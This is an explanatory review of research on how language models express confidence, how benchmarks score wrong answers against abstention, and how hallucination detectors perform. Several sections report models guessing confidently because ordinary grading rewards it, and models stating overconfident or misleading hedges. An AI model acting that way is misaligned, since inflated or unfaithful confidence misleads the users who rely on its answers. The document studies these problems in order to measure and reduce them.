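In one example, the model said with 85% confidence that York was the first UK city to be a European City of Culture, but the right answer is Glasgow. The probe's estimate was 66%, so the training text kept York and changed the stated confidence from 85% to 66%.

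The researchers tested the result on new trivia questions and on three other sets of factual questions. The table gives the average for the other three sets.

| Source of confidence for Qwen3-14B | ECE, trivia | ECE, other sets | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original stated number | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| Original number, rescaled | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.825 | 0.714 |
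| Trained on the share of sampled answers that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Trained on the probe's estimate for each answer | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.928 | 0.783 |
| Trained on the probe's average for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.930 | 0.785 |

Rescaling almost eliminated the calibration error on trivia but left a large error on the other sets, where the model was right only about a quarter of the time. A model could lower its ECE on such hard questions just by stating lower confidence, but the higher AUROCs show that the trained model also got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. When Xi and colleagues repeated the training without replacing the numbers, the ECE on the other sets stayed at 0.522, so the new numbers produced most of the improvement.

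The probe's estimates made better training labels than the actual share of right answers, although that share measured accuracy more precisely. Xi and colleagues suggest that the estimates are easier to learn because they depend on information already in the model's hidden states. If the model's accuracy on a question depends on something its hidden states don't reflect, the model can only memorise that accuracy, which doesn't help with new questions.

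The probe mostly detects which questions the model tends to answer correctly. When the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same trivia question, the probe separated them with an AUROC of only 0.65. It also does poorly on self-consistent errors. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the model gave the same wrong answer to some questions in all four orderings of the options, and every source of confidence stayed high on them, between 0.65 and 0.89. The trained model inherits this weakness from the probe.

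Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. A model that states confidence *p* earns 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. If its true chance of being right is *q*, its expected reward is

*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*²,

which is highest when *p* = *q*. With a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average and stating 100% earns 0.40. This reward equals one point for a right answer minus the answer's contribution to the Brier score, so the model gains from being accurate as well as from being honest.

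Training reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating 35.8% would give a Brier score of 0.23, so the model had learned to do more than lower its confidence on every answer. The share of its errors that were strongly overconfident, with stated confidence above 0.7, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker in its chain of thought whenever a step seemed unreliable. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Unlike a confidence score at the end, a marker lets a system look something up before the model finishes its answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses with a properly formatted answer line rose from 59% to almost 100%, so some of the accuracy gain may come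 from better formatting rather than knowledge.

Training of this kind can fail if too few of the examples express low confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, began with Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia answers. The original plan trained only on questions whose most common answer was right, so nearly every example had a confidence of 95%. The model learned to state high confidence regardless of the question, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

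When Cacioli added the questions that the model usually got wrong, the AUROC rose to 0.774, but the model's stated confidence was now almost always 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it gave at 5% and 77% of those at 95%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. Cacioli had not planned this second experiment in advance and describes it as exploratory.

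### Scoring words against internal confidence

Words such as "probably" don't come with an exact number, so ECE can't score them directly. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced a score for faithful calibration that compares two quantities between 0 and 1. *Decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would give to a claim, judging only by its wording. *Internal confidence* is the share of 20 more sampled answers that don't contradict the claim. A language model estimates both. For an answer that makes one claim,

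faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

Suppose a model writes that sotorasib "probably" blocks KRAS G12C, and a reader takes this to mean 70%, which is a decisiveness of 0.7. If 14 of 20 further answers agree with G12C, the model's internal confidence is also 0.7, so the faithfulness is 1. Without "probably", the decisiveness would be about 1 and the faithfulness about 0.7.

A model with high internal confidence in nearly every answer could state everything as fact and still get a high simple average of these scores. The 2024 paper therefore sorts answers into ten groups by internal confidence, averages the scores within each group, and then averages the ten group scores with equal weight. The resulting measure is conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges scores 0.5 because its faithfulness on each answer equals its internal confidence, which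 averages 0.5 across the groups.

Models given ordinary prompts scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged. With a prompt to hedge if uncertain, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about obscure subjects. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with scores around 0.5 or lower without such a prompt and up to 0.2 higher with one.

A score of 0.70 is lower than a model would get by wording every answer to suggest a 50% chance of being right. Such a model would be 0.25 away from its internal confidence on average, so it would score 0.75 even though its hedging never varied. Both papers describe 0.5 as the score for a random level of decisiveness, which is correct if the model chooses randomly between complete certainty and complete doubt. A level chosen uniformly at random from the whole range would score 0.67. A cMFG above 0.5 therefore isn't enough to show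 that hedges follow confidence. The correlation between hedging and confidence is better evidence, and both papers found it to be weak.

### Do models have their own meaning for "probably"?

These scores are based on the assumption that a model uses hedges as people do. A model might use "perhaps" for the answers it is most confident in, which would still be informative if it did so consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests for this consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each model and question set, the researchers calculated the average internal confidence behind each hedge, then checked how well that average predicted the model's internal confidence when it used the same hedge again.

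The averages worked fairly well on new questions from the same set, but usually less well on other sets. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 within a set and 0.26 between sets. Someone who had learned how much confidence "likely" conveys in GPT-5's answers on one subject could therefore misjudge it badly on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but the confidence behind its hedges also varied very little from one hedge to another.

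Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash distinguish hedged statements from plain ones much more consistently than they distinguish "probably" from "possibly". When the researchers included "no hedge" as an option, the models' rankings of hedges from different sets had an average correlation of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without that option, the correlations fell to 0.27 and 0.39.

### Hesitation in chains of thought

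Reasoning models often write phrases such as "wait, let me check", which a reader might take as low confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared the decisiveness of each reasoning step with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. The first came from token probabilities. The second combined these with hidden states and the confidence of earlier steps. For the third, the model continued ten times from the same point, and the researchers counted how many continuations were consistent with the original step.

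The three estimates disagreed about the same text. Over whole chains of thought, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with the one from repeated continuations. Yona, Geva and Matias argue that faithful calibration is achievable because a model's words need to match only its internal state, not the outside world. The disagreement between estimates complicates this argument because it is unclear which internal state the words should match.

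Gani and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions trained on long chains of thought. On graduate-level science questions, this training reduced the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.80 to 0.46, while its internal confidence rose slightly by both of their measures. The extra hesitation appears to be a style that the model picked up from its training text. Writing "wait" may still be useful if it leads the model to recheck a step, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the step is doubtful.

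Prompts that had improved faithful calibration in ordinary models made almost no difference to reasoning models. The average faithfulness scores for the main reasoning models were between 0.66 and 0.78, but these aren't comparable with the earlier cMFG scores because Gani and colleagues averaged only over the range of internal confidence that each model used. If that range were 0.6 to 1, a model that never hedged would score 0.8.

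### A faithful hedge can still be wrong

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and hedges each answer with "probably", meaning 70% confidence. If we ask each question again many times, 70% of the new answers agree with the original. The hedges are faithful, in that they match the model's consistency, but if only 40 of the 100 original answers are right, the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

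The difference is greatest for self-consistent errors. If a model names G12D in every sample, "Sotorasib blocks KRAS G12D" has a faithfulness score of 1, even though it is false. Adding "possibly" would give readers a better idea of the truth but lower the score. Yona and colleagues (2026) accept this. They call such an error a faithful hallucination and say that only better knowledge can remove it.

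### What readers make of it

People interpret hedges as ranges rather than exact probabilities. Terranova and colleagues collected about 5,000 judgements from native speakers of seven languages, who read answers with different hedges and gave the lowest and highest confidence the AI seemed to have. The average range was 22 percentage points wide in Italian, 23 in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers gave lower values to confident phrases than the other groups did, while Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to the most doubtful ones.

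Each language had only seven to ten readers, so a few unusual people could explain some of these differences. The researchers excluded anyone who gave a confident phrase a minimum below 40% or a doubtful phrase a maximum above 60%, which removed three of the ten Hindi readers. This rule probably removed some careless readers, but it may also have removed people who interpret the phrases differently.

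Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can tell from a model's explanation if its answer is right. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. With the models' normal explanations, people separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities separated them better, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out much of the information in those probabilities.

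On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% right. People who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high, so the overestimate may be smaller in ordinary use. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

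In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. People also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". But longer explanations didn't help them identify errors. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could be due to chance.

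According to a summary of earlier experiments in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can increase trust even when they barely support the claim.

Hedges that match the model's confidence can help people judge its answers. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases where the wording happened to fit the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. People's estimates of whether the model was right then became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time and were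 right only 33% of the time when they chose a different one.

Misplaced hedges may make people reject good answers. In a collaborative task described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted 59% of a model's wrong contributions. When the researchers used the known answers to hedge exactly those contributions, acceptance fell to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones barely changed. When they instead placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, 69% of the hedges fell on errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of hedged correct contributions fell from 87% to 49%. People also accepted slightly more of the unhedged errors, 62% instead of 56%, perhaps because they took the missing hedge as a sign of confidence. None of the changes with the model's own hedges was statistically significant.

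## How should a test score a wrong answer against "I don't know"?

Most tests give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a major reason models still invent facts, and propose that tests penalize wrong answers and announce the penalty in advance. Models abstain more often when a penalty is announced, but they still answer many factual questions they should decline.

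### Why training produces errors

Developers train a language model in two main stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict text from a very large collection and produces a base model, which post-training turns into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues first show why a base model would make errors even if its training text contained none. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, but their proof covers every kind of error.

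The proof links writing to an easier task, deciding whether a statement is valid. Half of the statements in this task come from the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can do the task because it gives every statement a probability. If there are *E* possible errors, the model accepts a statement whose probability is above 1/*E* and rejects any other. Then

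share of output that is wrong ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged − *V*/*E* − δ,

where *V* is the number of valid statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cut-off.

Suppose a model accepts 10% of the *E* possible errors and rejects true statements that make up 10% of the training text, so it misjudges 10% overall. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/*E*, so it writes one of those errors at least 10% of the time. If the model is calibrated, it gives all the statements it rejects, true or false, the same total probability as the training text does, which is 10%. Few of these statements are true and each has only a tiny probability, so nearly all of that 10% goes to false statements. The model therefore makes an error at least about 20% of the time.

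The last two terms in the formula are usually small. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is about 0.5%. Pretraining keeps δ small because simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions if δ were large.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. A base model's error rate on these facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once matter because we can use them to estimate how many never appear. In the same way, if a birdwatcher's 1,000 sightings include 50 species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5%.

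Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Their bound applies to base models that match their training text well, and post-training can teach a model to abstain. Better models can also avoid some errors. When Kalai and colleagues repeatedly asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

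### Why guessing wins, and a rule to change that

Kalai and colleagues argue that assistants keep guessing because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward it. For example, two models might each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 4 more right and scores 64, despite making 36 false statements.

Of ten popular benchmarks examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its guidelines suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing hallucinations. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores best when the search fails.

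Their proposed rule gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The prompt states the rule and tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above the threshold *t*. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, its expected score for answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. For a model that is 60% sure, this gives:

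| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | Abstain |

The paper gives the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2, which appears to be a slip, since the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, the break-even confidence would be 67%, so a model that was 60% sure should still abstain.

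The American SAT exam once penalised wrong answers too. Kalai and colleagues' new proposals are to state the threshold in every prompt and to apply the rule to the main existing benchmarks, rather than to specialised hallucination tests that developers can ignore. If the penalty were hidden, a high one would favour cautious models and a low one would favour models that answer more readily. Stating the threshold lets one model adapt to either, which Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. A tester can check for it by comparing the model's accuracy at different thresholds, without asking for a confidence score.

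### Objections

The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy under ordinary grading, but not how much of models' guessing comes from that grading. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, which fits their account but would also fit others.

One alternative explanation is that people prefer confident answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that the people who rate answers during post-training often favour fluent, confident ones over hedged ones, and that this preference carries over to models trained on their ratings. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) cites a similar argument by DeVilling. If this is right, changing the benchmarks won't be enough, and developers will also have to change what they ask raters to reward.

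A penalty also does little to reduce self-consistent errors, because it only discourages answers in which the model's confidence is below the threshold *t*. A model with 95% confidence in a wrong answer will still give it at *t* = 0.9.

Finally, the rule allows only three outcomes: right, wrong and "I don't know". It scores all errors equally and has no separate score for a hedge or a vague but true answer. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that three outcomes are better than two.

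### Do penalties change what models do?

Stating the scoring rule in a prompt changes how often a model answers. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told models that a right answer would score 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. They also asked for a confidence score and added general principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With these points, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 70%, so the rule is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' rule with *t* = 0.7.

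The table shows roughly what GPT-5 mini did per 1,000 questions from PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts. The last three columns give its total score under different penalties.

| Prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 453 | 517 | 30 | 453 | −64 | −1,098 |
| "I don't know" allowed | 226 | 64 | 710 | 226 | 162 | 34 |
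| I-CALM | 364 | 200 | 436 | 364 | 164 | −236 |

The first prompt scores highest under ordinary grading, even though more than half of its answers were wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the other two prompts are almost level, and with a penalty of 3, the prompt that led to the fewest answers is clearly best. The right trade-off between error and coverage (the share of questions a model answers) depends on the use.

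GPT-5 mini still answered too often under I-CALM's payoffs. 35.5% of its answers were wrong, so its answers earned 0.29 points on average. Abstaining earned 0.4, so the model would have scored higher by declining every question.

A count of abstentions doesn't show whether the model declined the right questions. Zong and colleagues therefore made models guess after each abstention, and calculated two shares:

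error capture = errors avoided by abstaining / all errors, including wrong forced guesses

correct retention = right answers given at first / all right answers, including right forced guesses.

Adding the share of errors avoided to the share of right answers kept, then subtracting 1, gives a score of 0 for abstaining at random and 1 for abstaining on exactly the questions the model would get wrong. With I-CALM, GPT-5 mini avoided 64% of its errors and kept 81% of its right answers, for a score of 0.44. When the prompt simply allowed "I don't know", it avoided 88% of its errors but kept only 47% of its right answers, for a score of 0.35. With that simpler prompt, Llama 3 8B answered just 0.2% of the questions.

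For GPT-5 mini, withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence scored 0.48, slightly better than I-CALM at the same coverage. Across the three models in the main test, however, I-CALM's average score was 28.7% higher than the best alternative's at the same coverage.

Training a model to follow the rule has proved harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues, who used the *t*/(1 − *t*) penalty as a training reward and found that the model ignored the threshold. He and colleagues blame a step in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation.

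Suppose two responses in a group of four are wrong and two abstain. At *t* = 0.5 the rewards are −1 and 0, and at *t* = 0.9 they are −9 and 0. After the division, the wrong answers get −1 and the abstentions get +1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect what the model learns. Most groups whose rewards varied had only two different rewards, as in this example.

He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, so that very large penalties wouldn't dominate the training. This scaling doesn't move the break-even point, because it applies equally to right and wrong answers. Averaged over eight benchmarks, their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model went from abstaining on 19% of questions to about 49% as the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That is still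 about nine points below the 90% the highest threshold requires.

The method worked well on mathematics but poorly on obscure facts. On grade-school maths problems, accuracy never fell below the threshold. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, accuracy fell short by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 for a model trained without any penalty. The new training avoided some errors by making the model abstain more, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. A 30-billion-parameter model fell short by 37 points.

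### What AA-Omniscience measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience that penalises wrong answers. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models have to answer from memory, without web search. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it leaves out the explicit penalty or threshold that Kalai and colleagues recommend.

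A grading model marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. A reply that admits ignorance but suggests two possible names counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right. The two main measures are

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted).

In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with *t* = 0.5. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the responses that aren't right, so it isn't comparable with HalluHard's rate, which is a share of all the claims checked.

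Version 1.1 came out in October 2026, with harder questions and corrections to faulty ones. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results from that December, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67. This means it answered 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is that 12% divided by the 21% of responses that were not correct, or about 57%. The published scores are rounded to whole numbers, so the exact rate could be between 51% and 63%.

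The other figures in the table come from results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in October, or are calculated from them. The fifth column leaves out partly right answers.

| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 4–5% | 11% | 7% | 54 |
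| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% | 46 |

Fable's results may include answers from another model, because Anthropic can redirect questions that its safety filters flag. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5, about 8% of tasks across its tests were redirected.

Fable's hallucination rate of 57% means that when it doesn't produce the right answer, it gives a wrong one 57% of the time rather than abstaining. Of all the answers it gives to these difficult questions, about 13% are wrong, and that is the figure that matters to someone deciding whether to trust one. Carbon usually abstains when it doesn't produce the right answer, so its answers are more reliable, but it also answers far fewer questions correctly.

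Which model is better for a user therefore depends on how serious an error is for them. With a penalty of 1, Fable leads Carbon by 13 points. With a penalty of 3, they are about level, with Fable at 43 and Carbon at 44. With a penalty of 9, Fable would score −29, Carbon about 17 and Argon about 29. These comparisons are rough, since the models might have abstained more if the prompt had specified a larger penalty.

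A model can also have a low hallucination rate while answering very few questions correctly. The lowest rate in December was 4%, for Carbon at its medium setting, followed by Argon. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, came next at 8%. If it answered 10% of the questions correctly, that rate would mean it got about 7% wrong and gave no full answer to the other 83%.

Results that Liquid AI, the developer of LFM3, reported for two earlier models show how much abstention can reduce wrong answers. Accuracy rose only from 7.3% for LFM2-8B-A1B to 8.7% for its successor, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, but the hallucination rate fell from 93% to 37%. The share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 86% to 33%.

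The net score avoids rewarding ignorance in this way, but a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested in 2025. A penalty of 1 also does little to discourage doubtful answers. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its wrong answers increased by about the same amount. The net score therefore stayed level, as it would if Fable 5.1 had answered a few more questions and got half of them right.

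The hallucination rate can rise when a model learns something. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. It would still get 12% wrong, but the share of its responses that aren't correct would fall from 21% to 20%, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. This also affects the overall ranking of models. In the Intelligence Index v5, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate, a weight of 5%. Fable would gain 0.10 points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination, so learning those answers would slightly lower its overall score, even though its net score on AA-Omniscience would rise by one point.

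## Do hallucination detectors find confident errors or mostly hesitant ones?

AA-Omniscience scores "I don't know" separately from a wrong answer, but most research on hallucination detectors doesn't. Kim and colleagues argue that the detectors therefore respond more to doubt than to confident error. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the uncertainty-based detectors they tested caught about two thirds of confident errors, but did worse on a small group of errors that the models kept asserting even when invited to say "I don't know". Nearly all the errors the paper labels "uncertain" were also confident answers.

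### What researchers count as a hallucination

Kim and colleagues audited 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% counted text that a source did not support, and 4% counted text that contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before explaining their own proposal to them. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said they had done so in their own work.

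The audit leaves out researchers who avoid the word. Tan and colleagues, for example, wrote about "error detection" because they found "hallucination" ambiguous.

The definition of hallucination can change how models compare. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tests what models know about particular entities. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B failed equally often on this test, but Llama declined to answer more often, so its hallucination rate was lower, at 30.0% compared with Gemma's 58.7%.

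### Labelling an error by rephrasing the question

Kim and colleagues also wanted to separate errors that a model could have avoided from those it could not. In 15% of the papers they audited, researchers concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, but most had not checked whether a different wording would fix the error. Their labelling test does this in five steps.

1. The model answers the original question. If it is right, there is no error to label.
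2. The model answers rephrasings that keep the meaning and add no hints, under several instructions and sampling settings.
3. If any reply is right, the error is a *semantic illusion*.
4. If no reply is right but at least one expresses uncertainty, the error is *uncertain*.
5. If every reply is wrong and confident, it is a persistent error.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from research on people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know it was Noah's ark.

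A reply counts as uncertain only if the model declines to answer or states 0% confidence, so a guess at 10% confidence counts as confident. This probably affects few labels, because the models nearly always stated high confidence in their wrong answers.

Take an imaginary lighthouse at Carrow Point that opened in 1862. The original question is "In what year did the Carrow Point lighthouse open?", and one of ten rephrasings is "When did the lighthouse at Carrow Point begin operating?" Here are five possible sets of replies, with one reply per wording:

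| Original question | Ten rephrasings | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1874 | 1874 ten times | Persistent error |
| 1874 | 1874 four times, other wrong years six times | Persistent error |
| 1874 | 1874 nine times, 1862 once | Semantic illusion |
| 1874 | 1874 nine times, "I don't know" once | Uncertain |
| "I don't know" | 1874 nine times, 1862 once | Semantic illusion |

In the second row, the wrong year changes with the wording, so a model can keep making an error without repeating the same wrong answer. The last two rows show a problem with the rules. The model that confidently answered 1874 is labelled "uncertain" because of its reply to another prompt, and the paper does not count that label as a hallucination. It does count "semantic illusion", the label given to the model that admitted not knowing.

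The real test collects many more replies. Ten rephrasings, each tried with every combination of three instructions and five sampling settings, produce 150. Kim and colleagues found that ten rephrasings were usually enough, because the labels agreed well with those from 30 rephrasings (a kappa of about 0.8). Adding rephrasings can change a label from persistent error to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit.

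### What changes when models may say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues used these labels to evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They tested the methods on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using short factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The methods received only the original question, without the rephrasings or the labels.

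They labelled the errors twice, first using three instructions that asked only for an answer, then adding a fourth: "If uncertain, say: I don't know." The table gives each label's share of the errors and the average percentage missed by seven detectors, all of which rely on some measure of uncertainty.

| Label | Share, answer only | Share, "I don't know" invited | Missed, answer only | Missed, "I don't know" invited |
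|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent error | 36% | 4% | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncertain | 2% | 32% | 22.9% | 30.8% |

The invitation moved most persistent errors into the uncertain group. The detectors missed half of the few persistent errors that remained and 30.8% of the uncertain ones.

These shares depend heavily on the prompts. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, also tested Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, and it declined to answer 95.3% of the questions with their ordinary prompt. GPT-3.5 declined 51.3% of questions, and 19.4% when they had it write its own paraphrases of each question before answering. A label therefore describes a model under particular instructions, rather than the model alone.

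Persistent errors were also much harder to correct. Methods that use uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but less than 4% of the persistent errors. Methods that add outside knowledge did best but corrected only about 20% of persistent errors, perhaps because the added text often didn't contain the missing fact.

Some of this difference follows from the labels. A question gets the "persistent" label only if many changes of wording and sampling have failed to produce a right answer, so another method that changes the wording or sampling will probably fail too. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the labels, which prevents the methods from exploiting them but doesn't remove the selection effect. Their better argument is that the difference also appears for methods that alter a model's internal computation instead of its prompt.

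### Most "uncertain" errors were confident answers

The paper concludes that hallucination detectors "mostly measure expressed uncertainty" because they flag uncertain errors most often. This would follow if the models had expressed doubt in the answers the detectors judged. The appendix doesn't give how often the models did so, but the label shares limit how often they could have.

Adding a fourth instruction can't change the model's reply to the original question or remove a right answer already given, so semantic illusions stay in their own group. The uncertain group grew from 2% to 32% of the errors, so at least 30 of those percentage points must have come from the persistent group, where every error included a confident wrong answer to the original question. At least 94% of the "uncertain" errors (30/32) were therefore confident answers, like the fourth row of the lighthouse table.

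The detectors' results fit this account. Splitting the original persistent group into 4 points that stayed persistent, 30 that became uncertain and 2 that became semantic illusions gives an expected miss rate of

(4 × 50.4% + 30 × 30.8% + 2 × 35.9%) / 36 ≈ 33%,

which is close to the 34.2% that the detectors actually missed before the split.

The detectors were therefore right to flag most of the "uncertain" errors, which are confident wrong answers and so count as hallucinations by the paper's own definition. The experiment suggests that a detector finds a confident error more easily if the model would have admitted doubt when invited to.

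Some detectors flag refusals as hallucinations. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. Its developers checked the system's answers with Lynx, a model built to detect hallucinations. Only 36% to 57% of Lynx's flags were correct, depending on the version of the system, because Lynx also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. The developers had GPT-5 reread every flagged answer to remove these false positives. A general-purpose model they tried first, gpt-oss-120b, also labelled refusals as hallucinations.

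### How reliable is the gap?

Miss rates varied widely across the seven detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points on persistent errors and 23.0 on uncertain ones when models could say "I don't know". Both are larger than the 20-point gap between the average miss rates. If the two averages came from separate sets of seven detectors, the gap would be only about 1.3 times its standard error, which could easily be chance. Because the same seven detectors produced both averages, the gap would be more convincing if nearly all of them showed it, but the averages and standard deviations aren't enough to tell whether they did.

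The 50.4% figure is also based on only 4% of the errors. With the answer-only instructions, persistent errors made up 36% of the total, and the detectors missed them about as often as they missed semantic illusions.

A miss rate doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would miss nothing and still be useless. When comparing detectors, one might find more persistent errors simply by flagging more answers. This is less of a problem when comparing one detector's miss rates on two kinds of error, since the same threshold applies to both.

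### A right answer may be a lucky guess

Kim and colleagues take one right answer as a sign that the model can access the relevant knowledge. But suppose a model has narrowed the lighthouse's opening to 20 possible years and picks one at random for each rephrasing. The chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

and in 30 attempts it is 79%. They checked that the rephrasings didn't make the right answer more probable on average, which rules out hints but not luck.

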